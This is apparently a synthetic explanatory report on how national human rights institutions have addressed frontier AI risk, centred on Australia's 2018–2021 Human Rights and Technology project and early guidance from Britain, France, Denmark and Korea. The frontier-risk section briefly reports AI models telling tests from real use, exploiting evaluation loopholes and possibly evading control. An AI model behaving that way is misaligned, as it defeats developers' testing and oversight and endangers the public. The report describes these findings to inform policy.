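# National human rights institutions and frontier AI risk: what their guidance covers and what it omits

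## National human rights institutions, equality bodies and frontier AI risk

A national human rights institution (NHRI) is an independent state body set up by law to promote and protect human rights. It advises the government and parliament, reports on human rights in the country, educates the public and, in many countries, hears complaints. Examples include India's National Human Rights Commission and the Danish Institute for Human Rights. Equality bodies have a narrower role, which is to promote equal treatment and help victims of discrimination. Since 2018, many bodies of both kinds have published reports, guidance and advice on artificial intelligence, most of which focuses mainly on discrimination and due process.

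Over the same years, governments and AI developers began to worry that someone might use the most capable AI models to cause mass harm, or that people might lose control of the models. These larger-scale dangers are usually called frontier risk. To judge whether rights institutions have dealt with them, and whether their mandates would allow it, readers first need to know what the institutions are and what they publish.

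### The Paris Principles and accreditation

The standard for judging an NHRI is a short text known as the Paris Principles. Participants at a conference in Paris drafted it in 1991, according to *National Human Rights Institutions* by the German Institute for Human Rights. The UN General Assembly welcomed the Principles and annexed them to its 1993 resolution, *National institutions for the promotion and protection of human rights*.

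The Principles call on each state to give its institution "as broad a mandate as possible" and to set out that mandate in the constitution or a statute. The institution submits opinions, recommendations and reports to government and parliament on any human rights matter, whether or not anyone has asked for them. It examines both bills and existing laws. It may take up any violation it chooses, hear any person, obtain the documents it needs and address the public directly. To protect the institution's independence, the state should provide adequate funding and appoint members for a fixed term. The members should represent a range of groups in society, such as trade unions, universities and associations of "eminent scientists".

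The Principles therefore do not bar an institution from writing about engineered pandemics, though some of its functions suit the subject better than others. The power to take up a situation of violation presupposes that somebody's rights have already been violated, so it is hard to apply to a disaster that has not happened. The power to comment on bills has no such limit, and an institution can tell parliament, before anyone has died, that a draft AI law leaves people's lives unprotected. Discrimination, "in particular racial discrimination", is the one wrong the Principles single out for public campaigning.

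National law determines how much of this broad mandate an institution has. The Asia Pacific Forum, the region's network of NHRIs, says that each institution's mandate is set by its founding law and argues that it should be read as broadly as possible. Some European mandates have grown. The *2025 Update on National Human Rights Institutions accreditation status and mandates* (2025), from Luxembourg's human rights commission (CCDH), summarises an overview by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights that recorded new competences in child rights, equality and AI, along with continuing problems with resources and independence.

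The Global Alliance of National Human Rights Institutions (GANHRI) checks institutions against the Principles through a peer review called accreditation. Four NHRIs, one each from Africa, the Americas, Asia and the Pacific, and Europe, form the sub-committee that reviews applicants, and the UN human rights office serves as its secretariat, according to the United Nations' *Activities of the Global Alliance of National Human Rights Institutions* (2024). The applicant submits its founding law, staffing, budget and latest annual report, and civil society groups can submit their own accounts. The sub-committee questions the applicant, tries to reach consensus and makes a recommendation. The applicant then has 28 days to respond before GANHRI's 16-member bureau makes the final decision, according to the Asia Pacific Forum's *Guide to the international accreditation process*.

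Institutions that fully comply with the Paris Principles receive A status, and those that partially comply receive B status. An A-status institution can vote and hold office in GANHRI and can take part in the UN Human Rights Council in its own right. A B-status institution can attend GANHRI's meetings but cannot vote. GANHRI reviews A-status institutions every five years.

GANHRI counts 119 NHRIs in its annual report for 2025. A year earlier it had 118 members, 91 with A status and 27 with B status. The number of countries is slightly smaller because the United Kingdom has three A-status institutions, one each for Great Britain as a whole, Scotland and Northern Ireland.

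An institution can lose its A status. *India* (2026), a joint statement by human rights groups, recounts that in March 2025 the sub-committee recommended downgrading India's commission from A to B over doubts about its independence, and that GANHRI's bureau rejected the commission's challenge. Malaysia's commission, SUHAKAM (2026), announced its re-accreditation with A status in June 2026. These reviews assess independence, powers and breadth of mandate, not technical knowledge, so an A grade is no particular reason to expect a good paper on AI.

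### Neighbouring bodies

Several other public bodies write about AI and rights. An equality body, such as Sweden's Equality Ombudsman, works from discrimination law, which usually covers private employers and service providers as well as the state. A data protection authority enforces the law on personal data. France's authority, the CNIL, can fine a company or order it to stop processing data, which is far more than most NHRIs can do.

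An ombudsman investigates complaints about maladministration by public authorities, so Sweden's Parliamentary Ombudsmen, for example, ordinarily could not investigate a private AI developer. A parliamentary human rights committee consists of serving legislators. The UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which draws its members from both Houses, scrutinises bills and holds inquiries, as an NHRI might, but it is part of the parliament that an NHRI is supposed to advise from outside.

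States combine these roles in different ways. Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission is both an NHRI and an equality body. France's NHRI is a consultative commission, the CNCDH, and a separate Defender of Rights is both ombudsman and equality body. When one body has two roles, readers need to know in which role it wrote a text, because there is no reason for guidance to employers on discrimination law to mention pathogens, but there might well be for general advice to parliament on regulating AI.

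### What the institutions publish, and whom it binds

Most of the published work on AI takes one of five forms.

| Kind of text | What usually prompts it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry report | The institution's own decision, or a request from government | Nobody |
| Guidance | A need to explain existing law to public bodies or firms | Nobody directly, though a court may have to take a statutory code into account |
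| Submission to a consultation | A call for views from a ministry, committee, regulator or UN body | Nobody |
| Opinion on a bill | A draft law | Nobody; the legislature stays free to ignore it |
| Complaint decision | A petition from a person or group | The parties, and only where national law says so |

The Paris Principles provide for institutions to give opinions and reports "on an advisory basis". They make complaint handling optional. A state may authorise its institution to hear individual cases, seek a friendly settlement and, within limits set by law, issue binding decisions. Practice varies by country. Denmark's Board of Equal Treatment, a complaints tribunal separate from the Danish NHRI, issues decisions that bind both parties, whereas the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights hears discrimination cases but issues non-binding findings.

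India's Chief Justice, Surya Kant, told the country's human rights commission in October 2026 that its influence came from credibility earned over time, not from the coercive force of its orders, the Hindustan Times reported in *NHRC has grown into trusted address for aggrieved*. He said it had registered more than 2.4 million cases in 33 years. The dispute over the commission's independence complicates his claim about its credibility, but the remark describes the position of most NHRIs fairly well. What they write about AI works by persuasion. It helps legislators by identifying problems and recommending measures, so it doesn't help them with dangers that no institution mentions. Complaint decisions are the only form of NHRI output that can bind, but they are also the least likely to address frontier risk, because each begins with a wrong that somebody has already suffered.

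### Frontier risk and the present evidence

Leaders at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park asked for a shared scientific account of advanced AI. The second edition of the resulting *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) appeared in February 2026, with guidance from more than 100 experts and an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. It makes no policy recommendations, and its definitions are a convenient starting point.

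A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many tasks and that firms can build into many products. Large language models, which draft letters, write code and answer medical questions, are the most familiar example. A program that only scores loan applications falls outside the definition, even if it causes harm. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use the leading general-purpose systems every week. An institution can write at length about AI while considering only programs like the loan scorer, so the word "AI" in a title doesn't show that a document covers general-purpose models.

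Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause mass harm, for example with biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure. The *International AI Safety Report* includes it in a broader category, malicious use, which also covers fraud, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery. These are serious wrongs with identifiable victims, and rights institutions have good reason to address them, but a paper on deepfake pornography does not cover catastrophic misuse.

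The evidence on biological weapons in Bengio and colleagues is suggestive but indirect. Several AI companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing such weapons. These results do not demonstrate the danger, though companies do not lightly add restrictions to their own products. The evidence on cyberattacks comes from actual use. Security analyses by AI companies indicate that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools in their operations. The companies are well placed to observe this use, but they are also interested parties, and assisting an attack falls well short of causing a power grid failure.

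Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and control is hard or impossible to regain. Published definitions differ a good deal. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, compared a range of them and found that some presuppose machines more intelligent than humans, while others require only a sufficiently capable machine. Some definitions concern control and others oversight. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models leaves open the possibility that people could recover control, whereas the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* describes a state with no clear path to regaining it.

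Stix and colleagues distinguish three degrees of loss of control, according to how severe an event is and how hard it is to stop. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and can be contained only with difficulty, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as an event can be, and their example is human extinction. They placed twelve scenarios from the literature on this scale, using economic impact as a rough proxy, and caution that the boundaries are not exact. They do not estimate how likely any scenario is. The definition used here includes bounded and strict loss of control but not deviations.

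The exclusion matters because rights institutions use similar terms with a different meaning. In writing on automated decision-making (the use of software, with or without AI, to make or inform decisions about individuals), "human oversight" usually means that an official should be able to review and overturn a result. If an official approves every result without reading it, oversight has failed, and people may lose benefits they are entitled to. But the agency can still switch the software off, so a passage on this problem is not about loss of control.

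Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that AI models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. This makes a passed test less reassuring, but it does not show that developers are about to lose control of their models. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing frontier risks in 2025. Most such measures remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to make some of them legal duties. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments: acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed. Rights institutions face the same choice when they advise those governments.

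They also face a division, drawn by others, between frontier risks and human rights. The Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at the 2023 summit, listed misuse, control and cybersecurity among frontier AI risks, and recognised human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy as broader impacts. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* still covered bias and privacy. The 2026 edition dropped both to concentrate on frontier risks and left the wider concerns to other assessments, including that of a UN scientific panel. This is a sensible way to keep a long document manageable, but it separates human rights from the risk of mass death, which the Paris Principles do not require.

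### Three questions and four kinds of silence

We can judge how far a text engages with frontier risk by asking whether it deals with general-purpose models, catastrophic misuse, and loss of control. Each of these three questions has four possible answers.

| Answer | What the text contains |
|---|---|
| Absent | No mention of the subject, under any name |
| Named | A mention without explanation, such as one item in a list of dangers |
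| Analysed | An account of how the harm could arise, how likely it is, or which rights it would affect |
| Subject of a recommendation | A request that a government, regulator or company do something about it in particular |

A document counts as covering a subject if it discusses the substance, whatever terms it uses. A 2019 paper could not have used today's terms, but if it discusses a language system usable for many tasks, it covers general-purpose models. A recommendation counts only if it is aimed at the subject. Many institutions ask for human rights impact assessments, which are structured studies of how a project may affect people's rights and how to prevent or remedy the harm. A demand for such studies of all AI systems would logically include the most capable models, but it does not show that anyone had those models in mind. A higher place on the scale also does not always mean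 a more useful document. An institution can call for a ban in one line without explaining it, and a careful analysis that makes no recommendation may be worth more to readers.

"Absent" will be a common answer to some of these questions, and it can mean different things. Sometimes the technology did not yet exist. An institution that published in 2018 had no general-purpose chatbot to examine, as OpenAI released ChatGPT only in November 2022. An early publication date is a better reason for omitting products than for omitting ideas, since writers on computing had discussed machines beyond human control for decades. Institutions that published after the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 have little excuse based on timing.

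Institutions sometimes omit frontier AI risk because nobody asked them about it. If a ministry consults on algorithms in recruitment, for example, the submissions will be about recruitment. This explains gaps in submissions much better than gaps in an institution's own inquiries, because the Paris Principles let an NHRI choose its subjects.

In other cases, a consultation asked about catastrophic harm and the institution's reply did not address the question. Finding these cases requires reading the call for views alongside the response. The institution may have lacked staff or expertise, or believed that other respondents would cover the point, but the reply alone is seldom enough to tell which.

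Finally, an institution may have considered the risk and set it aside, perhaps because it regards the danger as speculative or thinks that attention to it draws effort away from people AI is harming now. This is the only case in which silence reflects a judgement about the risk, and only the institution's own words can establish that it made one. Unless such words, a date or a consultation document can explain the silence, the entry should stay at "absent", without attributing a motive.

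The method limits what any negative result can show. Institutions publish in many languages, but English strongly influences what circulates between them. GANHRI's accreditation sub-committee, for example, works only in English, apart from its final reports. A sample assembled by an English reader will therefore over-represent Britain, Australia and the institutions that pay for translations, and under-represent much of Africa, Latin America and the Arab world. Some advice is also never published. Under the Paris Principles an institution "may decide to publicize" its opinions but need not, so a private letter to a minister about biological weapons would leave no public trace. One published recommendation on loss of control is enough to prove that an NHRI can make one, but finding none in a set of texts supports a much more cautious conclusion about the 119 institutions than about the texts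 themselves.

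## Australia's Human Rights and Technology project, 2018 to 2021

The Australian Human Rights Commission ran one of the longest early inquiries into AI by an NHRI, from July 2018 to 2021. It could choose its own questions, had scientists and lawyers to advise it, and finally asked the government to create an "AI Safety Commissioner". Its recommendations on AI deal mainly with the use of software to make decisions about individuals, although it was as likely as any rights institution to recommend action on frontier risk before ChatGPT.

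### How the Commission ran the inquiry

Edward Santow, then Australia's Human Rights Commissioner, led the project. The Australian Human Rights Commission began it with the *Human Rights and Technology Issues Paper* (2018), launched at a conference in Sydney, and took written submissions until October. It planned a discussion paper for early 2019 and a final report by early 2020, but both came about a year late. The discussion paper appeared in December 2019, and the public had until 10 March 2020 to comment, according to Digital Watch's *Australian Human Rights Commission explores human rights implications of AI*. The final report is dated March 2021, and the Attorney-General tabled it in Parliament in May.

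The Commission held roundtables, interviewed experts and collected submissions from companies such as Microsoft and Telstra, professional bodies such as the Law Council of Australia, and campaigners such as Digital Rights Watch. In an account held in the Asia Pacific Forum's library, it called this the most extensive public consultation ever undertaken on human rights and AI. The consultation was certainly wide, but this is the Commission's assessment of its own work.

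Four partners contributed expertise and some of the project's resources: the foreign ministry, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills, the legal publisher LexisNexis and the University of Technology Sydney. The Commission kept sole responsibility for the content. Its unpaid expert group included Australia's Chief Scientist, its Ambassador for Cyber Affairs, a senior judge and Toby Walsh, a professor of AI who had campaigned against autonomous weapons. A lack of technical advice is therefore unlikely to explain anything the project left out.

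Two rounds of consultation added detail to the project's July 2018 plan but did not change its outline. The 2018 paper asked the public which issues the Australian Human Rights Commission should concentrate on, but it already contained a chapter on AI and decisions that affect human rights and another on accessible technology for people with disability. The Commission's *Human Rights and Technology Discussion Paper* (2019) opened its part on AI with two chapters about such decisions. The final report in 2021 had two areas of focus, decision-making and disability access.

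### Thirty-eight recommendations in four parts

*Human Rights and Technology Final Report* (Farthing, Howell and colleagues, 2021) sets out the Commission's conclusions. *Human Rights and Technology Final Report • Summary* (2021) lists all the recommendations.

| Part | Subject | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| A | A national strategy on new technology | 1 |
| B | AI in decisions by government and business | 2 to 21 |
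| C | An AI Safety Commissioner | 22 and 23 |
| D | Technology that people with disability can use | 24 to 38 |

Part D contains fifteen of the 38 recommendations, and they are the most specific. The Commission asked, for instance, that free-to-air television services carry at least 14 hours of audio-described programmes a week, rising later to 21. It could build on the Disability Discrimination Act and consult a well-organised constituency, but most of the questions about AI had no comparable law or constituency.

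Part A rests on a legal premise that also matters for frontier risk. Farthing and colleagues wrote that international law requires the Australian government to take active steps to protect human rights, including from threats posed by new technologies. Lawyers call this a positive obligation, meaning that the state must act to protect a right as well as refrain from violating it. The Commission based a national strategy of regulation, education and investment on this premise, but did not ask how far the duty extends when a technology might endanger a great many lives at once.

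Public trust was the other main argument. A 2020 survey of 2,575 Australian adults found that only about one in three were willing to trust AI. In a survey the Commission paid for, between 74% and 78% of respondents said they would trust an automated decision at least a little more if it came with safeguards such as human checks or stronger legal protection. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *Human rights meet artificial intelligence* identified trust as the report's central thesis and judged the recommendations "reasonably moderate" compared with some of the rules for digital platforms then being discussed overseas.

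### What counts as an AI-informed decision

Part B concerns what the Commission called AI-informed decision-making, which covers decisions in which AI is a "material factor" and which have a "legal or similarly significant effect" on an individual. The wording about effects comes from Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. The Australian definition is wider in one respect, because it also includes decisions that a person makes with substantial help from AI.

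The Commission found "AI" harder to define. The UNSW Allens Hub, a university centre for technology law, had urged it to describe the project's scope in clearer terms than "artificial intelligence". Farthing and colleagues conceded that the term was vague but saw no alternative that people would readily understand. They used it for a cluster of techniques, including machine learning and some forms of automation, and quoted a description from an expert group of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development in which AI makes "predictions, recommendations or decisions". A system that writes essays or computer code fits that list awkwardly, though the wording does not clearly exclude it.

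The duties the Commission proposed are heavier for government than for business:

| Safeguard | Government | Companies and other private bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights impact assessment | Required by law before use, with public consultation | Encouraged, with official guidance and a public register |
| Notice that AI was used | Required by law, with information on how to challenge the decision | Required by law |
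| Reasons | No decision by a system that cannot produce reasons or a technical explanation | Research into explainable systems; a court or regulator may hold a failure to produce information against the company |
| Human review | A right to have an independent tribunal reconsider the merits | Guidance on good practice |
| Liability | Existing public law | A presumption that whoever is responsible for the decision is liable for it, even if software made it |

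The assessment for government would have to check that the system complied with Australia's human rights obligations, had a basis in legislation and allowed for review by human decision-makers. It would also have to check whether the system automated a choice that the law leaves to an official's discretion.

The published texts are not quite consistent on private companies. According to the executive summary, the Commission recommended legislation to prohibit opaque or "black box" AI in private-sector decisions, and a practical means of appeal to a body that could review those decisions. Neither measure is among the 38 numbered recommendations, so a government working only from that list would have missed both.

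James North of the law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth, in *Unpacking the Australian Human Rights Commission's recommendations for AI regulation*, described the reforms as a way to ensure that the law treats AI-informed decisions no differently from human ones. This is a fair account of most of Part B. A person refused a benefit by software should be able to ask why and appeal, as they can when an official refuses it.

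### A home loan, step by step

Santow's foreword lists home loans among the areas where people had already seen worrying uses of AI. A loan officer might, for example, refuse an applicant because the bank's software scored her as a bad risk.

The first step is to ask whether AI was a material factor. Here it was, because the officer relied on the score. If he had judged the file himself and used AI only to correct the spelling in his letter, AI would not have been a material factor, and none of the new duties would apply.

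She had no legal right to the loan, so a refusal arguably leaves her legal position unchanged. But it may decide where she can live, which is surely a "similarly significant" effect, and the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

Both conditions are met, so the bank would have to tell her that it had used AI. It could not escape liability by blaming the software. If she suspected that the score penalised her for her ethnic origin, she could bring a discrimination complaint under existing law. A court with power to order the bank to produce information could draw an adverse inference if the bank said its system was too opaque for it to comply. She would still have no right to a fresh decision from an independent tribunal, although she would have had that right if similar software had cut her social security payment.

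The same steps give a different result for frontier AI risks. If someone uses a chatbot to plan the release of a pathogen, AI may well be a material factor in what they do, but no official or company has made a decision about an identifiable person, so the safeguards do not apply. Even if one stretched the definition to treat the attack as a decision with significant effects on its victims, notice, reasons and a right of appeal would not help them.

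The same test would apply if the bank had built its scoring software on a large language model, because the test depends on how the bank uses AI and not on the type of AI. The Commission's scheme could therefore cover particular uses of a general-purpose model, but it placed no duty on the developer who trains the model before anyone has decided what to use it for.

### Algorithmic bias and the pause on facial recognition

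The Commission used "algorithmic bias" to mean unfair or discriminatory results from a tool for AI-informed decisions, often caused by statistical bias. Its examples came from criminal justice, advertising, recruitment, healthcare and policing. It considered whether to reform discrimination law or explain it better, and its only recommendation on the subject was that the government pay the Commission to write guidelines on how existing federal law applies. This recommendation is modest, given that algorithmic bias is at the centre of most rights institutions' work on AI, and it rests on the assumption that the law is broadly adequate but people do not know how to follow it.

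The Commission went much further on facial recognition. The technology makes more errors with some racial groups than with others, and a mistaken match can lead police to the wrong person. The Commission was also concerned that even a system that recognised everybody correctly would make mass surveillance easier. It asked federal, state and territory governments to legislate on facial recognition and other biometric technology (technology that identifies people from their bodies), and to introduce a moratorium until that legislation took effect. It also asked for a right to sue over serious invasions of privacy.

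The moratorium was narrower than some of the coverage suggested. It would have applied to decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect and to other uses with a high risk to human rights, such as policing. People could still have unlocked their phones with their faces. Sadler, in *HRC calls for an AI Safety Commissioner*, reported a call to halt "facial recognition and algorithms in important decision-making", but the recommendation covers only biometric technology. iTnews' *Human Rights Commission calls for temporary ban on 'high-risk' govt facial recognition* presented the moratorium as a limit on government. Governments were to introduce it, but the text does not restrict it to them, so it could also have covered private users.

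The proposal was an exception to the Commission's general rule. Farthing and colleagues held that regulation should normally target the outcomes of using a technology, and that few technologies need rules of their own. A footnote gave nuclear technology and aviation as existing exceptions and added biometrics. A single nuclear or aviation accident can kill many people, so the Commission had in effect accepted that some technologies are dangerous enough to regulate directly. The footnote could have been a starting point for placing duties on the developers of the most capable AI models, but the Commission used it for facial recognition, where there was already evidence of harm and considerable public anger.

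The moratorium also shows that an NHRI can ask governments to stop using a technology until adequate laws govern it. The Commission did so without proof of how much harm Australian police had done with the technology.

### The AI Safety Commissioner

Chapter 10 contains the proposal that sounds closest to frontier risk. The project included the idea of a new public body almost from the start. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Input Paper* (2018), written for the Australian Council of Learned Academies, has a section headed "Responsible innovation organisation". By the discussion paper of December 2019, the Commission was proposing an AI Safety Commissioner. This proposal seems to have developed from the earlier one, and if so, the word "safety" was added during the project.

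The Commission gave three reasons for the new office. Agencies and companies were often unsure how to use AI lawfully. Regulators struggled to do their jobs as the bodies they supervised adopted it. Legislators were under pressure to set rules for a technology that was changing quickly. In Farthing and colleagues the commissioner would have four functions:

- to build the technical capacity of existing regulators;
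- to monitor and investigate trends in the use of AI, especially where the risk to human rights was high;
- to give policy makers independent expert advice;
- to issue guidance to government and business on complying with the law and with ethical requirements.

Capacity-building was the first of these and perhaps the most important. A banking regulator has to supervise a bank whether clerks or software assess its loans. The Commission thought each regulator should understand how AI affected its own field and have a specialist to turn to, though it did not expect every regulator to become expert in AI engineering. InnovationAus' *Act now on tech to avoid another robodebt*, an interview with Santow, likewise described help for existing regulators as a key focus. Robodebt was a government scheme that used automated income averaging to raise unlawful debts against people on welfare, and it was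 the failure Australians were most likely to think of when they heard about automated government.

The Commission also recommended that the office audit the government's existing uses of AI, lead a taskforce on AI-informed decisions, explain how to generate reasons for those decisions, and develop a tool to help companies carry out impact assessments. For most of these tasks, the Commission said another expert body could do the work instead, presumably so that it would not have to wait for a new statute.

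The commissioner would advise and investigate. The two recommendations that define the office give it no power to license an AI system, fine its owner or order it off the market. The office would therefore resemble an NHRI, which also relies on persuasion, more than a regulator like France's data protection authority.

The office was to be statutory and independent of government in its structure, operations and mandate. It was to receive adequate resources, "wholly or primarily" from the Australian government. "Primarily" would allow other funding, but the recommendation does not specify the source. The government could create a new body or place the office inside an existing one. The commissioner would have to consider the effects of AI on vulnerable and marginalised people and would convene an advisory council with a range of expertise.

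### What "safety" meant in 2021

The Australian Human Rights Commission wanted the office to promote safety and protect human rights "in the development and use of AI". The recommendation did not define safety, but the surrounding text describes the purpose as building public trust in the safe use of AI, chiefly through guidance on the law and help for those who apply it. *Australians deserve tech that protects their rights* (2021), the Commission's media release for the report, lists policing, social security and banking as examples of high-risk areas. In Cosmos' *What do we want?*, Santow said the proposal was partly about capacity for "keeping us safe" and partly about having a trusted source of expertise.

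Safe AI, then, meant AI that did not treat people unlawfully or unfairly or intrude on their privacy. Santow wrote in the foreword that AI could open the door to "dystopian threats", naming mass surveillance and the unaccountable use of power by governments and corporations. Two sentences later he wrote: "At its worst, the use of AI can result in unfairness or even discrimination". This wording suggests that he did not have engineered pandemics in mind, though a line in a foreword should not be read as a considered ranking of harms.

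Since 2023 governments have used the word "safety" differently. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit, and the institute has mainly tested the most capable models, often before release. Its staff examine whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, and whether it might evade human control. In 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute, a name even less associated with discrimination.

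The Australian commissioner would have started with a use of AI and assessed whether it complied with the law, whereas a safety institute starts with a model and assesses what it can do. The commissioner would have needed mostly lawyers and policy specialists, with some engineers, while a safety institute needs mostly engineers, with some lawyers and policy specialists. The Commission also wanted a statutory office outside the government's control, but the British institute is part of a ministry.

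The two ideas do overlap. One of the report's three principles for accountable AI is that people should test decision-making systems before using them in ways that could harm individuals, and monitor them afterwards. Safety institutes also exist to test systems before deployment. The commissioner's power to monitor trends in AI was broad enough to include the rise of general-purpose models. An office established in 2021 would have been more than a year old when ChatGPT appeared, and might well have turned to frontier risk sooner than a ministry did. The mandate allowed this, but none of the tasks the Commission set for the office required it.

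### The report and the three questions

A few passages in the Commission's texts come close to the subject. Its 2018 paper notes the physicist Stephen Hawking's suggestion that AI could one day outperform humans and replace them altogether. The remark opens a section on human rights and technology, and the next examples are brain implants for degenerative disease and robots that behave like people. The Commission used Hawking's suggestion to illustrate how technology might change what it means to be human, and did not treat it as a danger that a government should prevent.

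The same paper lists technologies that can both help and harm. A 3D printer can make a prosthetic limb or a gun, and a drone can deliver blood or fire a weapon. The Commission cited a news story for the drone example, about AI researchers who had called for a boycott of a South Korean university over "killer robots". These are examples of misuse, but on a scale far below mass harm.

A footnote to the final report's executive summary mentions autonomous weapons again, listing them with the future of work and the effect of social media on democracy as pressing human rights issues outside the project's two areas of focus. The footnote shows that the Commission thought the weapons important but chose to leave them to others. Frontier risk is a different subject and is not on the list, so the footnote does not show that the Commission made the same choice about it.

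None of the 38 recommendations in 2021 is about general-purpose models, catastrophic misuse or loss of control, so none of these reaches "subject of a recommendation" on the scale set out earlier. The recommendations also do not mention artificial general intelligence (a hypothetical system as capable as a person across most kinds of mental work) or existential harm, and neither do the foreword and executive summary, which are the parts a busy minister would read. The 2018 paper rates "named" for loss of control because of Hawking's remark, though that rating is generous.

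This is partly excusable given the report's date. OpenAI had opened its large language model GPT-3 to selected developers in June 2020, nine months before the report. Given a few examples in a prompt, GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and write a plausible short article without retraining for each task, so a general-purpose model already existed. But it often invented facts and became incoherent in longer arguments, and few members of the public had used it. The UK government's *Rapid Technology Assessment* (2023) dated the dramatic increase in AI's ability to generate content to 2022. An NHRI that had chosen its subject in 2018 could reasonably have missed GPT-3.

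That excuse is harder to apply to the Commission's silence on catastrophe and loss of control, because it had come across the idea by July 2018, when it cited Hawking. The Commission may have thought the danger remote, outside its competence, or outside the scope of a project that already had two large subjects. The last is the most natural guess, given its explanation for leaving out autonomous weapons, but no statement by the Commission settles the matter.

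### What the government did

In June 2021, a month after the report reached Parliament, the government published an AI Action Plan worth A$124 million. The government was already preparing the plan while the Commission was writing its report, so the timing is weak evidence that the Commission influenced it.

One recommendation did become law. The Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024 allows people to sue over serious invasions of privacy. The Australian Law Reform Commission had asked for such a right years earlier, so the project deserves at most part of the credit. The Act also requires organisations, from December 2026, to describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. That falls short of the Human Rights Commission's proposal, which would have required the bank to tell the woman refused a loan that it had used AI in her case.

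The proposal for an AI Safety Commissioner made less progress. In April 2023, in a submission held by the Asia Pacific Forum, the Commission was still telling the United Nations what such an office "could" do. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Human Rights in the Digital Age* (2023) urged countries without an independent AI body to strengthen their existing regulators in the meantime. By 2026 the Commission was suggesting that Australia's AI Safety Institute might partly fill the role.

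## First guidance in Britain, France, Denmark and South Korea, 2020 to 2022

Four more national institutions and a European network published guidance or advice on AI between 2020 and 2022. The Australian Human Rights Commission had mostly asked for new laws, while several of these bodies focused on how to check a particular system before and after deployment. Their two most developed methods, the human rights impact assessment and the British equality duty, work well for a welfare algorithm or a hiring tool. Both begin by identifying a system's purpose and the people it affects, which the developer of a general-purpose model often cannot do.

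### Five texts and their readers

The Danish Institute for Human Rights published its guidance on 23 November 2020, as Kernell (2020) announced in *Danish Institute for Human Rights publishes guidance*. Kernell and Veiberg (2020) explain in *Guidance on Human Rights Impact Assessment of Digital Activities* that the Institute started the project itself because existing methods of impact assessment suited large physical projects better than software. It paid for the work from its general funding from Denmark's foreign ministry. Outside contributors included staff of Facebook, Google and Microsoft. The guidance is mainly for consultants who carry out assessments and for the companies and public bodies that build or buy digital products. It covers systems from search engines and facial recognition to cloud computing and machine learning. Kernell and Veiberg want assessors to consider all human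 rights and warn that starting with only privacy or discrimination could leave blind spots.

*Regulating for an Equal AI* recalls that in 2018 the board of Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, noticed that no European study had examined AI from the perspective of equality bodies and decided to produce one. Two barristers, Allen and Masters (2020), wrote the report for Equinet's members. It covers AI and automated decision-making in relation to the right to equality. According to their short summary, *Regulating AI*, they mapped what members were already doing and gave practical advice on identifying the effects of AI on equality. A later article, *The role of European equality bodies to address algorithmic discrimination*, takes from the report the points that equality bodies need guidance on applying existing law to AI and that they should check that their mandates give them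 adequate powers. The article itself places bodily harm and mass surveillance outside their role.

France's NHRI, the CNCDH, also chose its own subject. It unanimously adopted its *Opinion on the impact of artificial intelligence on fundamental rights* on 7 April 2022, while EU institutions were negotiating a regulation on AI and the Council of Europe was considering a treaty. The opinion is advice to public authorities on both, and its 19 recommendations cover AI in government and business. The rights it discusses include privacy, equality, a fair trial and freedom of assembly. The CNCDH wanted bans on all social scoring, public or private, on most remote biometric identification in public places, and on most emotion recognition. For other systems it asked for impact assessments, continuing supervision and a right to human review.

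In May 2022 the National Human Rights Commission of Korea announced guidelines on developing and using AI, as Cho reported in *Human Rights Commission Establishes AI Human Rights Guidelines... Recommends Government Compliance*. The commission recommended them to the Prime Minister and the relevant ministers, and asked the government to ensure that public institutions and others followed them. Their stated aim was to protect human dignity and fundamental rights. The commission's report for 2022, held in the Asia Pacific Forum's library, lists the guidelines among the year's key decisions. Park's *Human Rights Commission Urges Inclusion of Human Rights Protection in AI Legislation* reports that the commission had named discrimination and surveillance as dangers in an earlier opinion on a bill to promote the AI industry.

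Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) published its guidance, *Artificial intelligence in public services*, on 1 September 2022 as part of a three-year strategy that made discrimination in AI a priority (EHRC, *Equality watchdog takes action to address discrimination in use of artificial intelligence*, 2022). The guidance is for people in public bodies who use AI or train others to use it, and for contractors who deliver services on a public body's behalf. It explains one legal duty, the public sector equality duty, and provides a checklist. Although the EHRC is Britain's NHRI, it wrote the guidance as an equality body and expressly left out breaches of the Data Protection Act and of the Human Rights Act, which protects the right to life.

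The EHRC also planned to work with 30 local authorities and other public bodies from October 2022 to learn how they used AI in services such as benefit payments, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Watchdog to monitor how public bodies use AI*.

### A human rights impact assessment, phase by phase

Kernell and Veiberg divide an assessment into five phases: planning and scoping, data collection, analysis, mitigation, and reporting. They illustrate the analysis phase with an algorithm that helps judges decide sentences by estimating whether a defendant will flee or reoffend.

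To plan an assessment, the team first needs to define the place, product and stage in the product's life that it will cover. For example, it might study one version of the software, used only at sentencing in one country's criminal courts. The team needs legal, technical and local knowledge. It should also involve the people whose rights are at stake, whom the Danish guidance calls rightsholders, early enough to influence the terms of reference.

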